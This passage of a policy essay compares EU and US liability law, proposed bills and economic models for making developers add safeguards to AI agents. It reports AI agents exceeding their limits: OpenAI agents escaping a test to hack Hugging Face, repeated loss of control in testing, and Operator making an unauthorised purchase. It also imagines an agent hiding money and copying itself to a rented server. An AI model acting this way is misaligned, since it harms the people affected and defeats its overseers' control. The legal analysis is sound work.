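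Only people, not companies, have a right to compensation under the directive, so Hugging Face could not have used it against OpenAI even if the agents had erased everything on Hugging Face's servers. The exclusions make sense for a law developed for exploding bottles and faulty appliances, but many agents are used in offices, where most of what they can damage belongs to a business.

Agents already on the market by 9 December stay under the 1985 rules until a substantial modification makes them count as new products, which might happen when a developer installs a much more capable model. Member states also have to pass national laws implementing the directive by that date. If a state is late, people there would have to rely on its older law, because they generally can't invoke a directive directly against a private company.

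The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission withdrew because it saw no prospect of agreement, would have filled part of the gap by helping people sue under national negligence laws. Courts could have ordered providers and users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. If a victim proved that a developer had breached its duty of care, and the breach was reasonably likely to have led to the AI system's harmful action, the court could have presumed that it did. For other systems, courts would have presumed this only when the link was excessively difficult to prove.

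Companies could also have used these rules, for any loss that national law compensates. French law generally compensates financial loss caused by carelessness, while German law does so only in limited circumstances. A French company that lost money to a hijacked agent would have gained more from the proposal than a German one. Both would still have had to prove that the developer was careless, which is often the hardest part. The withdrawal therefore probably hurt victims less than the directive's name suggests.

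### How US courts judge a design

US courts use two main tests for a defective design. Some courts ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Others weigh the dangers of the design against its usefulness and the cost of making it safer, much as in the Hand test. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose summaries of the law influence many courts, adopted the second approach in 1998. Under its version, the injured person must identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk and show that the product was not reasonably safe without it.

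California uses both tests and makes the second one easier for victims. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), its Supreme Court held that once a victim shows the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

The reasonable alternative design can be an interlock. In *Bexiga v. Havir Manufacturing* (1972), a young worker sued the maker of a punch press that had crushed his hand. His expert proposed a control with two buttons, one for each hand. The manufacturer had left it to the companies that bought its presses to install safety devices, as was customary in the trade. The Supreme Court of New Jersey held that this custom did not protect a manufacturer that could feasibly have installed the device itself, and ordered a new trial.

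Many sellers of agent platforms follow a similar custom. Staufer and colleagues found that they mostly leave guardrails to the customer. Someone injured by an agent from such a platform could rely on *Bexiga*. But a press maker knows that every press has a ram, whereas a platform seller may not know whether a customer's agent will handle payments or lunch orders. A court might reasonably expect the seller to provide a payment cap and let customers set the amount.

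The victim would have to describe the interlock and show that it was feasible at the time and would have prevented the harm. The developer could reply that the interlock would have made the agent less useful. If the victim proposed CaMeL, the developer could cite the 13-point drop in the strongest models' success rate in tests. It would have much more trouble arguing against a payment cap or a recycle bin for deleted files. Design-defect law therefore puts the most pressure on developers to adopt interlocks that take little away from an agent's usefulness and are already in use elsewhere.

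A verdict for the victim awards money but doesn't order the manufacturer to change anything. However, the next victim can point to the same missing interlock, so leaving it out soon becomes expensive. Juries have accepted such arguments against a table saw maker and against Tesla. Liability is less predictable than regulation because another jury may approve the same design or prefer a different interlock.

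US courts also have not settled whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of a chatbot app, rather than the ideas it expressed. Florida's attorney general has since sued OpenAI over ChatGPT under both strict liability and negligence, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Developers often argue that a chatbot only conveys information. That argument is weaker for an agent that deletes files or sends money, because the harm comes from what the agent does.

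### Two accidents under both systems

Suppose a couple asks an agent to free up space in their online storage, and it permanently deletes their only copies of 20 years of family photographs.

In Europe, the directive covers the loss because the photographs are private data. The couple could argue that people expect an agent to check before it erases irreplaceable files, or at least to keep deleted files for a while. They would have a good chance of establishing a defect but might receive very little, because the directive covers material losses, such as a bill from a data-recovery firm, and leaves compensation for distress to national law. If the storage company can restore the files for free, the couple has probably lost nothing that the directive covers. If one of them is a photographer who also uses the pictures for work, the directive excludes those pictures altogether.

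In the United States, the couple's reasonable alternative design would be a recycle bin that keeps deleted files for 30 days. It costs little and would have saved the photographs. However, some courts might not treat digital files as property, and courts seldom award damages for sentimental value. The developer's terms may also cap its liability and require private arbitration.

Suppose the couple would have paid €5,000 to keep the photographs, and a court awards them €500. The developer bears a tenth of the harm, so *s* is 0.1. The developer therefore has a financial reason to add the recycle bin only if the bin prevents at least ten times as much harm as it costs. A recycle bin may well meet that condition, but many costlier limits would not.

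In the second accident, a fraudster plants new bank details in an invoice, and a company's accounts agent sends €50,000 to the wrong account. The evidence of a bad design is just as strong here, because the developer could have made the agent accept account numbers only from the company's supplier records.

The company still has no claim under the EU directive, since it isn't a human being and its loss is purely financial. A self-employed builder who lost the same amount couldn't claim either, and a private customer whose savings the agent gave away probably couldn't. They would have to rely on their contract with the developer or on national negligence law.

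Most US courts would reach a similar result by applying the economic loss rule, which generally bars product liability claims for purely financial losses. Courts expect buyers to protect themselves through contracts, but a small company usually has to accept standard terms that limit the developer's liability.

### Three proposals in Congress

The AI LEAD Act, a U.S. Senate bill from Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would close part of this gap by creating a federal right to sue AI developers under rules much like those for other products. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* traces the bill partly to a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts bills for conservative state legislators.

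A victim would have to identify a reasonable alternative design to win a claim for careless design, unless the developer's design was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill's definition of design includes unexpected skills and behaviours, so a developer could not defend itself by arguing that it never designed its agent to steal. Developers would also be strictly liable for defects that make a product unreasonably dangerous. The bill requires victims to identify an alternative design only in its rules on carelessness, so courts would have to decide whether the requirement also applies under strict liability.

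The bill counts financial injury as harm and bars contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, so the company that lost €50,000 would seem to have a claim. But the bill lists only attorneys general, individuals and groups of individuals as able to sue, even though its definition of a claimant includes companies. If a court followed the list strictly, the company would have to persuade an attorney general to sue for it.

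Hawley's other bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, comes closer to requiring interlocks. He introduced it with Chris Murphy, a Democrat, after the summer's attacks. It would make developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes the bill as an amendment to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Under the amendment, a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

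That test avoids a problem with existing law. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that prosecutors may be unable to use hacking laws against AI companies because those laws require proof of intent, a standard meant for human criminals. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers instead. Hawley spoke of reckless design when he announced the bill, but the test of what a developer should have known is easier to meet than recklessness. It would also give developers less reason to avoid testing what their agents can do.

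In OpenAI's case, the court would have to decide whether a closed test environment was a reasonable safeguard when the company left its monitors off. The bill doesn't specify a device, so developers would learn what is reasonable partly from such cases. The bill wouldn't help the couple or the company in the two accidents, because their agents already had permission to use the accounts.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of a third proposal, the CLAIM Act, on 7 October. The act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Third parties include companies like Hugging Face that never agreed to use the agent. The couple and the company are customers, so they would probably gain less from it.

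Such a law's effect on design would depend on whether developers had to pay even when they had taken reasonable care. If reasonable care remained a defence, victims would still have to identify a precaution the developer had not taken, such as an interlock.

All three bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to introduce them again.

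### California's law and the suits against OpenAI

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue in their defence that the AI acted autonomously. They can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, that something else caused it, or that somebody else was partly to blame. The law removes a defence but creates no new duty to take precautions. Its effect may be modest, because Ramakrishnan found no developer that had used that defence.

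The law's first major test came on 29 September 2026, when Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint relies on California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" gains access to a computer or causes someone else to. LASST cites Assembly Bill 316 to stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents, rather than the company, did the hacking. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

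Assembly Bill 316 doesn't establish that OpenAI acted knowingly. To show that, LASST alleges that the company knew its agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards, as Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports. The alarm in June and the outage in July give the allegation some support, although knowing that agents have reached the internet is different from knowing that they will attack a particular company. LASST may also have trouble establishing its right to sue, because the computer crime law gives that right to owners of the affected computers and data, and Hugging Face has chosen not to sue.

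California can sue OpenAI over its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face without Hugging Face's cooperation. Attorney General Rob Bonta did so on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI created a public nuisance by developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the complaint also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its testing, in breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law. Bonta wants OpenAI to give up profits from these practices and pay $2,500 for each violation.

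Much of the case will probably depend on what OpenAI could have foreseen. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. Some of those incidents came before the attack, including one at RubyGems, a public library of software. If the count also includes later incidents, it is weaker evidence of what OpenAI should have known in July.

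OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a challenge every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson pointed to the technical reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The case was still at an early stage in early December.

The fines alone might not change OpenAI's calculation. They would total $200,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, though they could be far larger if it counted every customer whom OpenAI misled. The state's request for an injunction matters more for design. LASST has also asked for an order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

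A judge could order OpenAI to prevent hacking and leave the method to the company. The judge could also go further and require a specific interlock, such as live monitoring of every test or an automatic stop at the first unauthorised connection. A judge ruling after the accident would know much more about how OpenAI's safeguards failed than a legislator could have known before it, in the spring. But the order would bind only OpenAI, so its rivals could go on running similar tests without the interlock.

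## The case for using interlock mandates and liability together

A legislature can require interlocks and still let injured people sue. US law already combines the two approaches for other hazards. A drug company must test a new medicine before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will approve it for sale, and may still owe compensation if the medicine injures someone. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) noted in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* that economists nevertheless tended to treat safety rules and lawsuits as alternatives, and advised governments to pick whichever cost less to administer. The best-known argument for using both comes from two papers that Steven Shavell published in 1984.

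### Four factors that favour rules or lawsuits

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares the two approaches on knowledge, ability to pay, the chance of escaping a lawsuit, and administrative cost.

Liability works well when the people creating a risk know more about it than regulators do. Someone cutting down a tree in their garden, for example, can judge better than a regulator whether it will hit the neighbour's garage. Regulators may know more about technical hazards, such as chemicals that cause cancer. Developers understand their own agents better than regulators do, but a regulator that collected incident reports from every developer could notice dangers that a single company would miss.

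Rules have an advantage over liability when an accident could cost more than the company responsible owns, as with a burst dam or a hotel fire. The same is true when victims are unlikely to sue because the harm is hard to trace, appears years later or is spread thinly. An agent that leaked a little information about each of a million people could do a lot of damage without giving any one of them a good reason to sue. Courts could partly correct for this by raising damages. Shavell calculates that if victims sue only half the time, doubling the award restores the full incentive to take care. Raising damages doesn't help, however, when the company can't pay the original award.

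Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation. Regulators have to check companies whether or not anything goes wrong, while courts examine a company's precautions only after someone has been harmed. Shavell (2012) develops this point for negligence in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*. The advantage may be smaller for some interlocks on agents, such as payment caps, which an inspector can test in minutes.

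Liability suits an agent that might delete a family's photographs, since the victims would know what happened and the developer could afford to pay. Interlock mandates are better suited to an agent that could shut down a power grid, because the developer might be unable to pay for the damage.

### Three developers under each approach

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts knowledge, ability to pay and the chance of a lawsuit into one model. Each company knows how much harm its own accidents would cause. The regulator knows only how that harm varies across companies, so it has to set the same standard for all of them. Under liability alone, a company that could cause harm *h*, owns assets *y* and faces a lawsuit with probability *q* chooses the spending on precautions *x* that minimises

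*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

where min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the company's assets. If *q* is below 1, or *y* is below *h*, the company spends too little. Under regulation alone, every company spends exactly what the standard requires, which is too much for some and too little for others. When both apply, each company spends whichever is greater, the amount the standard requires or the amount it would have chosen because of liability.

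For example, suppose three developers sell payments agents like the one described earlier, each to a different kind of customer. Without an interlock, each agent has a 2% yearly chance of an accident. Basic limits cost €2 million and reduce the chance to 0.8%, and human sign-off costs €7 million and reduces it to 0.5%. Unlike the companies in Shavell's basic model, the developers also differ in how much they can pay and how often victims sue them.

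| Developer | Harm from one accident | What it can pay | How often victims sue | What it expects to pay per accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €500 million | €200 million | Half the time | €100 million |
| B | €2,000 million | All of it | Always | €2,000 million |
| C | €50 million | All of it | Always | €50 million |

Under strict liability, each developer adds the cost of precautions to the damages it expects to pay. With no interlock, for example, A expects to pay 2% of €100 million, or €2 million a year. With the basic limits it would spend €2 million on precautions and expect to pay another €0.8 million. These are the totals for each design, in millions of euros a year:

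| Developer | No interlock | Basic limits | Sign-off | What it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2.8 | 7.5 | No interlock |
| B | 40 | 18 | 17 | Sign-off |
| C | 1 | 2.4 | 7.25 | No interlock |

B and C make the right choice for society because they pay for all the harm they cause. A's accidents cost an average of €10 million a year (2% of €500 million), but strangers bear most of that. The basic limits would reduce the total to €6 million a year, including the cost of the limits.

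A law that required the basic limits, with no liability, would correct A's choice. But B would have no reason to add sign-off, and C would have to buy limits that cost more than the harm they prevent. With both the law and strict liability, A installs the limits because it has to, and B adds sign-off because it would otherwise expect to pay more in damages. Counting all the harm, whoever bears it, the yearly costs to society in millions of euros are:

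| Developer | Strict liability alone | Mandate of basic limits alone | Both | Best design for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 17 | 18 | 17 | 17 |
| C | 1 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1 |
| Total | 28 | 26.4 | 25.4 | 24 |

Using mandates and liability together costs the least of the three approaches. It still costs €1.4 million more than the ideal, entirely because C has to install limits it doesn't need.

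The mandate becomes much more valuable if developers underestimate the danger. Suppose B believes accidents are a twentieth as likely as they really are. Under liability alone, it would expect to pay only €2 million a year without an interlock, so it would install none, and society would bear €40 million a year. The mandate would hold that cost to €18 million. Shavell reaches a similar result in an extension of the model, for a danger that the regulator understands but companies underestimate. The mandate can't help in this way if the regulator makes the same mistake, as it might have before July 2026.

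### Why liability lowers the best standard

Suppose there are three developers like C instead of one, as well as A and B. Liability alone then costs society 10 + 17 + 3 = €30 million a year, and using both costs 6 + 17 + 7.2 = €30.2 million. Adding the mandate makes things slightly worse because it saves €4 million at A but wastes €1.4 million at each of the three developers like C.

Without liability, the same mandate would be well worth having. With neither, the five developers would choose no interlock and cost society €53 million a year. The mandate alone would reduce that to €31.2 million, mostly by making B install the basic limits. Once B is liable, it adds sign-off voluntarily, so the mandate achieves much less.

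Shavell proves a general version of this result. A regulator working without liability should raise the standard *s* until another euro of precaution saves only a euro of harm at the average company:

1 = −*p*′(*s*) × (average harm across all companies)

Here −*p*′(*s*) is how much another euro of precaution lowers the chance of an accident. When companies are also liable, those that could cause the most harm may already do more than the standard requires, so lowering the standard doesn't change what they do. The regulator should then average the harm only across the companies the standard still constrains. That average is lower, so the best standard is lower too.

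In Shavell's numerical example, an accident causes between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on the company. The best standard without liability requires each company to spend $86.12 on precautions. If each company has $80,000 in assets and victims sue 90% of the time, the best standard falls to $70, and it makes only companies that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm spend more than they otherwise would. With $70,000 in assets and lawsuits 65% of the time, the best standard is $76. With $60,000 in assets and lawsuits 50% of the time, liability is so weak that no company spends more than the standard requires, so the best standard returns to $86.12 and using both is no better than regulation alone.

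Administrative costs aside, a well-chosen combination of mandate and liability can never be worse than liability alone, because the regulator could set the standard at zero. The mandate fails with three developers like C because it is too strict for them. A legislature could avoid this by exempting agents that can do little damage. The basic limits cost €2 million and lower the chance of an accident by 1.2 percentage points, so they are worth having only if an accident would cost more than about €167 million. A mandate that applied only above that level would cover A and B, exempt the others, and reduce the total to €26 million, the lowest possible. The regulator would need only a rough idea of how much harm each agent could do, perhaps based on how much money its accounts can move. That would be harder to estimate for an agent that writes code or has access to private records.

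### When nobody knows what a court will require

Kolstad and colleagues make a separate argument for combining mandates with liability, which applies even if every company can pay damages and every victim sues. Under a negligence rule, a developer has to choose its precautions before it knows what a court will consider reasonable, and that uncertainty can lead it to do too little or too much.

Suppose a developer's agent could cause €500 million of harm, and the developer could pay for all of it. The agent's accidents cost an average of €10 million a year without an interlock and €4 million with the basic limits. The developer thinks a court would find it careless 25% of the time without an interlock and 20% of the time with the limits. It therefore expects to pay €2.5 million in damages if it does nothing. With the limits, it expects to pay €0.8 million in damages plus €2 million for the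 limits themselves, a total of €2.8 million, so it leaves them out.

Developers can also take too much precaution when a small extra effort would almost certainly satisfy the court. If the same developer already has the basic limits, it might pay €500,000 for another check that prevents only €100,000 of harm, because the check would save it €800,000 in expected damages. In the general model, great uncertainty about the legal standard leads to too little precaution, and slight uncertainty leads to too much.

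A minimum standard helps when companies take too little precaution. It rules out the most lenient standards a court might have applied, so companies expect stricter courts and take more precaution than the minimum requires. The regulator should therefore set the minimum below the level of precaution it wants companies to reach. But if companies already take too much precaution, even a low minimum can increase the waste.

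The case for a regulatory minimum seems to apply to agents. Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering as an example of a technology so new that nobody could predict the legal standard, and courts have decided even less about agents. The argument doesn't support adding a mandate to strict liability, because a developer that must pay however careful it was doesn't need to guess what a court will consider careful. Kolstad and colleagues also assume that courts may demand more than the regulator does. If developers expect courts to be satisfied with the minimum, they have no reason to exceed it.

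### Whether compliance should protect a developer

A legislature that uses both approaches has to decide what happens when a developer installs the required interlock and its agent still causes harm. One option is a compliance defence, which reduces or removes liability for a company that met the regulator's standard. US courts generally treat compliance as evidence that a company took reasonable care, but a jury can still decide that it should have done more. Breaking a safety rule usually counts against a company much more than compliance counts in its favour, and under the new EU directive it can create a presumption that the product was defective. A mandate can therefore make it easier to win lawsuits against developers who break it, which gives them another reason to comply.

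The choice matters most for B, the developer that ought to do more than the mandate requires:

| Effect of meeting the mandate | What B does | Total cost for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Removes all liability | Stops at the basic limits | €26.4 million |
| Counts as evidence of reasonable care | Adds sign-off only if it thinks a court is likely enough to find the limits inadequate | €25.4 million or €26.4 million |
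| Makes no difference, as under ordinary strict liability | Adds sign-off | €25.4 million |

If compliance is only evidence, B has to guess whether a court would find the basic limits adequate. Accidents with those limits cost €16 million a year on average, and sign-off costs €5 million more than the limits. If sign-off would satisfy any court, B adds it only when it thinks there is more than about a 31% chance that a court would find the limits inadequate.

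Critics object that a full defence turns the legal minimum into a maximum. They are right in this example, because the defence removes the whole benefit of adding liability to the mandate. It would also give developers no legal reason to adopt a better interlock invented after the law passed.

Legal costs are the best reason to consider a full defence anyway. Under strict liability with no compliance defence, the three developers would pay victims an average of €11.2 million a year, while the resulting design improvements would be worth only €1 million a year. Legal costs above about nine cents per euro of compensation would exceed that benefit, and Polinsky and Shavell's estimate was more than ten times that. A negligence rule could produce fewer claims, since B would owe nothing once it had added sign-off. Liability is worth more, however, if the mandate misses an important danger. For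 example, a law might have required OpenAI to isolate its hacking tests from the internet and made compliance a full defence. If OpenAI's test environment had met that standard, the company would have owed nothing for leaving its monitors off.

In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Joshua Schwartzstein and Andrei Shleifer (2013) defend limits on liability for a different reason. Courts make mistakes, so some safe companies will have to pay damages after an accident, and others will stay out of the market because they fear it. Society loses when they stay out if their products would bring benefits they can't charge for. In the model, a regulator examines companies in advance and identifies those it thinks are safe without extra precautions. Those companies face lower damages, which encourages them to enter, while the others still face the full amount.

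The regulator also makes mistakes, so some dangerous companies will benefit from the lower damages. Schwartzstein and Shleifer conclude that approval should remove liability completely only if the activity is worth having even when a dangerous company takes no precautions. Otherwise approval should only reduce damages, so that companies still have some reason to keep dangerous products off the market. They think full protection "should be quite rare". It might suit some vaccines, whose benefits are very large, but not aircraft maintenance.

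The payments agent from earlier would not qualify. It brings €8 million a year in benefits, including €3 million to outsiders, but causes €10 million of harm without an interlock. Under this theory, approval could reduce its developer's damages but should not remove them. The theory also assumes that companies can pay what they owe, and approval helps only if regulators are good enough at telling safe companies from dangerous ones. Regulators would need to do this better than courts only if regulation replaced lawsuits altogether. Because these agents are so new, regulators may struggle to meet even the lower standard.

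In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that FDA approval of a medical device blocked the injured patient's claims under state law. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it held that approval of a drug did not block such claims. Those decisions depended on the wording of federal law and the powers of the states, while Schwartzstein and Shleifer consider only which rule would be efficient.

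### Safe harbours for AI developers

Some lawmakers have proposed safe harbours, which limit the liability of AI developers that meet certain conditions. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes two such bills. California's Senate Bill 813 would let the state's attorney general authorise private organisations to audit and certify developers. Certified developers could use their certification as a defence in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. The federal RISE Act would protect developers from liability for errors their systems make when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use them. In return, developers would have to publish detailed information about their systems, and would lose the protection if they acted recklessly or fraudulently.

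Supporters hope that protected developers will be more open about risks. That would address Ramakrishnan's concern that liability discourages developers from looking for dangers. But both schemes are voluntary, so a developer that expects to fail an audit can stay out.

Haykel also warns that private auditors might compete for customers by being lenient, and that an audit could go out of date within weeks. An attorney general might lack the expertise to notice either problem. Even a diligent audit can miss a fault. In February 2025 OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a *Washington Post* reporter's money on eggs without permission, although OpenAI had designed it to ask before buying anything.

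Haykel suggests more limited protection, such as a cap on damages. The cap would have to be high to preserve good incentives. Under strict liability, B adds sign-off only if it could owe more than about €1.7 billion for an accident, so a lower cap would affect its design in the same way as a full defence. Another option is to protect developers only from claims by customers who agreed to use a certified agent, and let strangers sue as before. Large customers could demand a guarantee in exchange for giving up their claims, but a small business that has to accept standard terms probably couldn't.

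### Penalties for leaving out a known precaution

Ramakrishnan proposes using liability to make developers match the precautions of the most careful company in the industry. Under the proposed law, a developer legally responsible for a catastrophe would face extra penalties or damages if it had left out a specific precaution that at least one comparable developer used, and if that omission could plausibly have caused the harm. The company's directors and senior managers could also have to pay personally.

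Such a law could encourage developers to adopt interlocks without requiring officials to choose them. If one developer introduced a better way to contain agents during tests, its competitors would have a reason to adopt it immediately. But developers would need to know what safeguards their competitors used, and many disclose little about them. Developers might also adopt a precaution that costs more than it is worth, because the proposal doesn't require the benefit to justify the cost.

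Larger penalties on the company would not change A's decision. A can pay only €200 million, and it would install the basic limits only if leaving them out could cost it more than €280 million in a lawsuit. If its directors were personally liable, they would be unlikely to have the other €80 million, although the risk of losing their homes might influence them more than the amount they could pay suggests.

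The penalty would also never apply if every developer left out the same precaution, which they might do if adopting it first meant losing customers. A mandate could solve that problem by requiring all of them to adopt it at the same time. Ramakrishnan now supports regulation alongside liability, but in 2024 he thought detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous abilities had not yet appeared in AI models. He now writes that they are emerging.

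## Whether developers would bear the cost of the harm

Liability leads a developer to design a safer agent only to the extent that the developer expects to pay for the harm it causes. Some developers could not pay for the harm their agents might cause. Even a rich developer may not have to pay, because victims may never learn what happened, may be unable to afford to sue, or may have signed away their claims. Supporters of mandates think these gaps are too large to rely mainly on liability, while supporters of liability think the law can close most of them.

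### Companies that cannot pay

Economists call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay in full for the harm it causes. Steven Shavell argued in "The Judgment Proof Problem" (1986) that such a company takes too little care and does too much of the risky activity, because it can lose only its own assets even if an accident would cost more. It also has little reason to buy insurance, which would mostly protect other people.

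Each accident involving the payments agent described earlier costs €500 million. The basic limits cost €2 million a year and cut the yearly chance of an accident from 2% to 0.8%. If the developer owns €150 million, that is the most it can lose. Under strict liability, it therefore expects to lose €3 million a year without the limits (2% of €150 million). With them, it expects to lose €1.2 million and pays €2 million for the limits, a total of €3.2 million, so it leaves them out. It would adopt them only if it owned more than about €167 million.

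A negligence rule works better here. If courts treat the basic limits as reasonable care, the developer pays €2 million to adopt them and owes nothing after an accident. It would otherwise expect to lose €3 million, so it adopts them. Any developer with more than €100 million would do the same, but below that amount neither rule is enough to make a developer adopt the limits.

Strict liability also has less effect on whether a developer releases an agent when the developer has little money. It kept the earlier agent off the market because the agent was worth only €5 million a year to its developer and customers, less than the €10 million in harm it would cause each year. A developer with only €50 million would expect liability to cost it €1 million a year if it released the agent without limits, so it would release it. Strangers would bear nearly all of the harm.

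A company close to failure may even prefer the more dangerous design. Suppose a start-up can earn €10 million by releasing an agent with limits, or €15 million by releasing it without them, but with a 10% chance of an accident that bankrupts it and leaves it with nothing. If the start-up already owns €100 million, it ends up with €110 million with the limits and an average of €103.5 million without them. If it owns €2 million, it ends up with €12 million with the limits and an average of €15.3 million without them. Leaving out the limits gives a higher average for any company that owns less than €35 million, and the advantage grows the less the company owns.

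### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence when the harm is enormous

Even the largest developers could not pay for the worst accidents. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than a trillion dollars that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of causing a trillion dollars of damage, while the other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of causing five trillion. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release.

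If the developer is worth $800 billion, for example, it expects to lose $8 billion with either release, although the riskier one adds $40 billion to the expected harm. Under negligence, the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer took reasonable care. If that raises its chance of escaping liability from zero to 25%, its expected loss from the safer release falls to $6 billion. It would then choose the safer release unless the riskier one brought in at least $2 billion more, which is a twentieth of the extra harm.

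Ramakrishnan also argues that under negligence, a company's lawyers can tell its leaders that better testing and safeguards might protect it in court. The lawyers can't say that under strict liability, so decisions may fall to businesspeople and programmers who worry less about the risk.

His second example has enough numbers to test the argument. A developer with $5 billion could cause a $200 billion catastrophe, and can choose between three levels of safety or none. The table adds the cost of each level to the damages the developer expects to pay, in millions of dollars:

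| Safety level | Chance of catastrophe | Total cost to society | Developer's cost under strict liability | Under negligence, if courts accept the advanced level | Under negligence, if courts accept only the comprehensive level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 4,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Basic ($10 million) | 1% | 2,010 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Advanced ($50 million) | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 | 50 | 75 |
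| Comprehensive ($200 million) | 0.1% | 400 | 205 | 200 | 200 |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic level. Under negligence, it chooses the advanced level if courts accept that as reasonable care, which halves the risk. But if courts require the comprehensive level, which is best for society, the developer goes back to the basic level, because complying would cost it $200 million and not complying would cost only $60 million. Complying would be cheaper only if the developer had more than $30 billion in assets.

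Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives this developer a significant incentive to adopt both higher levels. On these figures, the incentive is strong enough only for the advanced level. A mandate could require the comprehensive level, since the developer can easily afford $200 million while it is still in business. But regulators would have to know in advance that this level was worth having, and a start-up facing ruin might also gamble on not being inspected.

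### Harm that nobody traces or claims

Most accidents will be far smaller, and developers will be able to pay for them. But developers will pay only for losses that victims trace to the agent, sue over and recover. Suppose victims trace half of their losses to the agent, sue over 40% of those, and recover only half of the losses they sue over because of limits in their contracts. The developer would then pay for a tenth of the harm, even though none of these figures is extreme. The developer of the payments agent adopts the basic limits only if it expects to pay for more than a third of the harm.

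Courts could raise damages to correct for this, but they would have to guess how many claims were missing. Small losses are especially likely to go unclaimed. If an agent wrongly pays €300 from each of 10,000 accounts, the losses total €3 million, but it would not make sense for any one victim to hire a lawyer. In the United States, the victims could bring a class action unless they had agreed to settle disputes individually in private arbitration. An attorney general can sue on behalf of the public, as California's has over Hugging Face, but is likely to do so only in the most prominent cases.

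Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, points out that California knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI. Lopez, who runs the AI Rights Institute, imagines an agent that moves money into a digital wallet only it controls and copies itself to a rented server. Victims might never discover who launched it. Nobody has documented such an agent, though Lopez sees no technical obstacle.

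The Linux Foundation launched a project in November called the Agent Name Service, which would help people trace an agent to whoever is behind it, much as the domain name system helps them trace a website. Criminals would presumably not register their agents, so the service would be more useful if banks and websites turned away unregistered ones. Registration would then be a kind of interlock.

Criminals already use agents that others have made freely available. *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) describes a Cloud Security Alliance research note on a campaign in which three open-source agents allegedly worked together. They broke into at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 credit card records from two of them. The criminals are liable, but victims would have to find them, and the criminals may have no money that a court can reach. The developers of free software may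 also have little money, and they can't switch off copies that run on other people's machines.

Foreign developers raise a similar problem, since a US court can award damages against a company abroad but the victim may struggle to collect them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in April that Chinese open-source models would match the hacking abilities of his company's newest model within 18 months, according to a report that Ramakrishnan cites. The EU's new product liability directive lets victims claim from an importer when the manufacturer is outside the EU, but someone who downloads a model from a foreign website may not have dealt with an importer.

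A mandate on developers has the same weakness. No US regulator can make a Chinese laboratory add a safeguard to a model, and users of an open-weight model can remove many of the safeguards it has. A mandate can still apply to the companies an agent has to deal with. For example, a bank can refuse a payment from any agent, whoever developed it.

### Contracts that pass the loss to customers

US banks have recently rewritten their terms to make customers responsible for what agents do. *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026) sums up the message as telling customers that they are on their own. Citi changed its online terms in the third week of November, according to *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026). If a customer gives another company's agent access to an account, Citi treats everything the agent does as the customer's own act, even if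 someone has hacked the agent. JPMorgan and Bank of America have also warned customers that they could be liable for agents' mistakes, according to *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

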